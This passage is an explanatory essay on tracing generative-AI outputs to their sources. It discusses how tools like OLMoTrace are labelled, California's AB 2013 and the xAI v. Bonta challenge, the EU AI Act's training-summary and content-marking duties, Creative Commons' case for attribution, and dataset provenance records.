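Liu and colleagues describe OLMoTrace as a way to explore where models "may have learned to generate certain word sequences". That wording is careful, but others described the tool in stronger terms. At the launch, Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, told GeekWire and other reporters that it turns "a black box to a glass box". The Decoder headlined its news report *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*, and the newsletter The AI Economy, in *Meet OLMoTrace*, called it "The Tool That Shows Where AI Gets Its Info".

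The tool's evidence supports a plainer label, such as "These words also appear in the training data". An exact search misses paraphrases, so it can't show whether an output comes from training data, "creative combination, or imagination", although The Decoder also told readers that the tool does.

In the abstract of the Steerling paper, Madsen and colleagues write that the model "attributes the output" to training data, among other things, and then that a user can "retrieve similar training data". Only the second, weaker wording describes what the search does.

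*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) lists text similarity alongside influence functions and Shapley values as methods of training data attribution. A user who sees the word "attribution" therefore can't tell whether the tool estimated the training data's effect on the output or only compared texts. Google's "Watermark detected" is a better label because it names the finding.

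### The case for simpler labels

Few people will read a five-paragraph statement next to a song, and users tend to ignore caveats. A label with an artist's name might at least lead some of them to her work, so on this view partial credit is better than none. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) argues that attribution matters even when it is difficult, and points out that people also credit earlier work as a sign of respect.

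Crediting every source can be useless too. Weinberg (2024), in *AI Attribution*, asks whether being listed as one of 3 billion data points is meaningful attribution, and whether there should be a threshold below which an item isn't listed. A short list of the closest works may seem like a sensible compromise.

But a short label can also be accurate. "Similar to" takes up hardly more space than "Source". If users skip the caveats, they read only the label, so its wording matters more. The operator can put the rest of the statement behind a link. The operator only has to write most of it once, because parts such as the description of the collection and the error rates are the same for every output.

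Partial credit helps only if it goes to someone who contributed. If a search names the wrong artist, the right one still gets nothing and now has to dispute someone else's claim. A platform can list similar artists as a courtesy or to help users discover music, as long as it calls them similar. One answer to Weinberg's question about a threshold is to list only works whose similarity scores are higher than nearly all the control scores, which would limit the list to unusual resemblances.

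### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main disclosure rules in California and the European Union cover training datasets and whether content is AI-generated. A developer can comply with all of them without investigating the sources of any output.

| Rule | What the developer must provide | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2013 | A summary of the training datasets | Since 1 January 2026 |
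| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | A public summary of the training content | Since 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before then |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | A machine-readable mark on generated or manipulated content | Since 2 August 2026; since 2 December 2026 for systems that were on the market before August |

#### California's AB 2013

California's *Civil Code section 3111* (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. It applies to systems that are available to Californians and were released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns or supplied the datasets, how many data points they contain, when the data was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The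 law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft, or by federal agencies for national security.

The law requires limited detail. According to the law firm ECJ, an earlier version of the bill called for a "description of each dataset", which lawmakers replaced with the high-level summary. The firm argues that a single summary of all the datasets may not satisfy the law, because readers might learn very little about who supplied which data.

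Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Such a summary may give an illustrator the name of a dataset and a collection period, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Even a full list would show only that her drawing was in the training data.

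xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the law in *xAI v. Bonta*. It argues that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds its chatbot Grok, in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It also argues that the law is too vague and would take its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which the state can require more easily than other speech, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

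In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law for xAI while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". On appeal, xAI argued that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had put forward and that it wasn't enough to justify the law, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

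Others see a stronger public interest. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argues that accurate information about products helps people make informed decisions. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports on another brief, in which AI researchers warn that undisclosed training data can contain personal information, copyrighted material and the answers to tests used to evaluate a model.

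The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November and that the duty to publish summaries remains in effect. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, so a decision won't necessarily settle whether the law is constitutional. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine other disclosure laws. A win for xAI could make it harder for people writing provenance statements to find out whether a searched collection overlaps with a model's training data.

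#### The EU's training summaries

The EU requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its standard form as a "common minimal baseline". Providers must describe their main sources, including large public datasets, licensed data and data they collected from websites, but they can withhold some details as trade secrets.

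The duty to publish a summary of training content began on 2 August 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content* also lists a deadline of 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the AI Act's transition periods but not the dates for training summaries.

#### The EU's duty to mark generated content

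The amendment did change the dates for marking. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video. The duty applied to newer systems from 2 August, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms. Both dates have now passed. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that providers don't have to mark content already in circulation before August, so older generated pictures may carry no mark.

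Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to comply with the marking duty. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, the code generally calls for several layers of marking, and violating the duty can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

These rules are meant to help people recognise content that AI has generated or altered (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). A generator can therefore mark the harbour picture correctly without recording anything about the illustrator's drawing.

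### Creative Commons' case for attribution

Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of open licences, expects regulators to demand credit for individual outputs as well. Its article *Attribution in the Age of AI*, by Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan (24 July 2026), argues that missing credit is not an inevitable result of how AI works. The article cites a study in which leading chatbots with web search gave no attribution in more than 30% of their responses. The best systems did much better, so the researchers attributed the gaps to design choices as well as technical limits.

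Hardinges and Bejan are most optimistic about systems that retrieve documents. Claude, for instance, can divide retrieved documents into numbered passages and cite the ones that support its answer. Its Citations feature copies quotations from the documents. Pleias-RAG, a family of small open models, generates quotations along with the answer, so they may not match the source exactly. The two kinds of citation can look alike to a user, so an operator should check generated quotations against the documents.

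They accept that such citations "don't truly establish that a listed source caused an output", and are also cautious about influence estimates for training data. They point out that even a correct estimate may identify a text with no record of who wrote it. Their optimism is therefore justified for documents a system retrieves, but for training data it depends on better methods and records.

Their evidence that regulators are moving in this direction is a British rule from June 2026, in which the Competition and Markets Authority requires Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately, and to explain its methods to users. Unlike the Californian and EU rules, this rule concerns single results, but it covers the content in Google's search service and not the training data behind an answer.

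Payment schemes differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Comet Plus, a service from the AI search company Perplexity, pays participating publishers when their content is visited, cited in an answer or used by an AI agent, all of which the company can record. ProRata bases licensing and payment on attribution. Creative Commons notes that ProRata hasn't published its methods, so outsiders can't easily tell what it measures or how accurately.

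### Records that outsiders can check

Someone who doubts a provenance statement should be able to repeat the search. This is possible for Ai2's OLMo models because their training data is public. An outsider can search the data with a different encoder or look for copies that Ai2's tool missed. With enough computing power, they can also retrain a model without a named document.

Most developers don't publish their data, and even public datasets often lack basic information. Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026), in *Tiny model, full provenance*, cite a 2024 audit which found that popular dataset-hosting sites omitted licence information for more than 70% of datasets. Their project, Apache Sourcelume, provides a standard format for recording where a dataset came from, who handled it and which licence covers it. Each record has a permanent identifier, so people can find it and compare it with others.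 The team has tried the format on the public training corpus DFM Mímir, checking each dataset against the tables in the corpus's report.

Sourcelume also has a record for models, which lists the datasets a model trained on, the number of tokens from each, and each dataset's share of the total. The developer marks the list as "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed". Nierbeck and Goodyear argue that an honest refusal to disclose is also worth publishing. The operator of a search tool could use such a record to describe how much of the model's training data the tool's collection covers, instead of using a vague phrase such as "images from the web".

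Sourcelume doesn't determine whether a record is true, and "complete" is only the developer's claim about the dataset list. Outsiders can test that claim if the listed datasets are public. If the model reproduces a long, unusual passage that was not in the prompt and has no copy or near-copy in any of those datasets, the list is probably incomplete.
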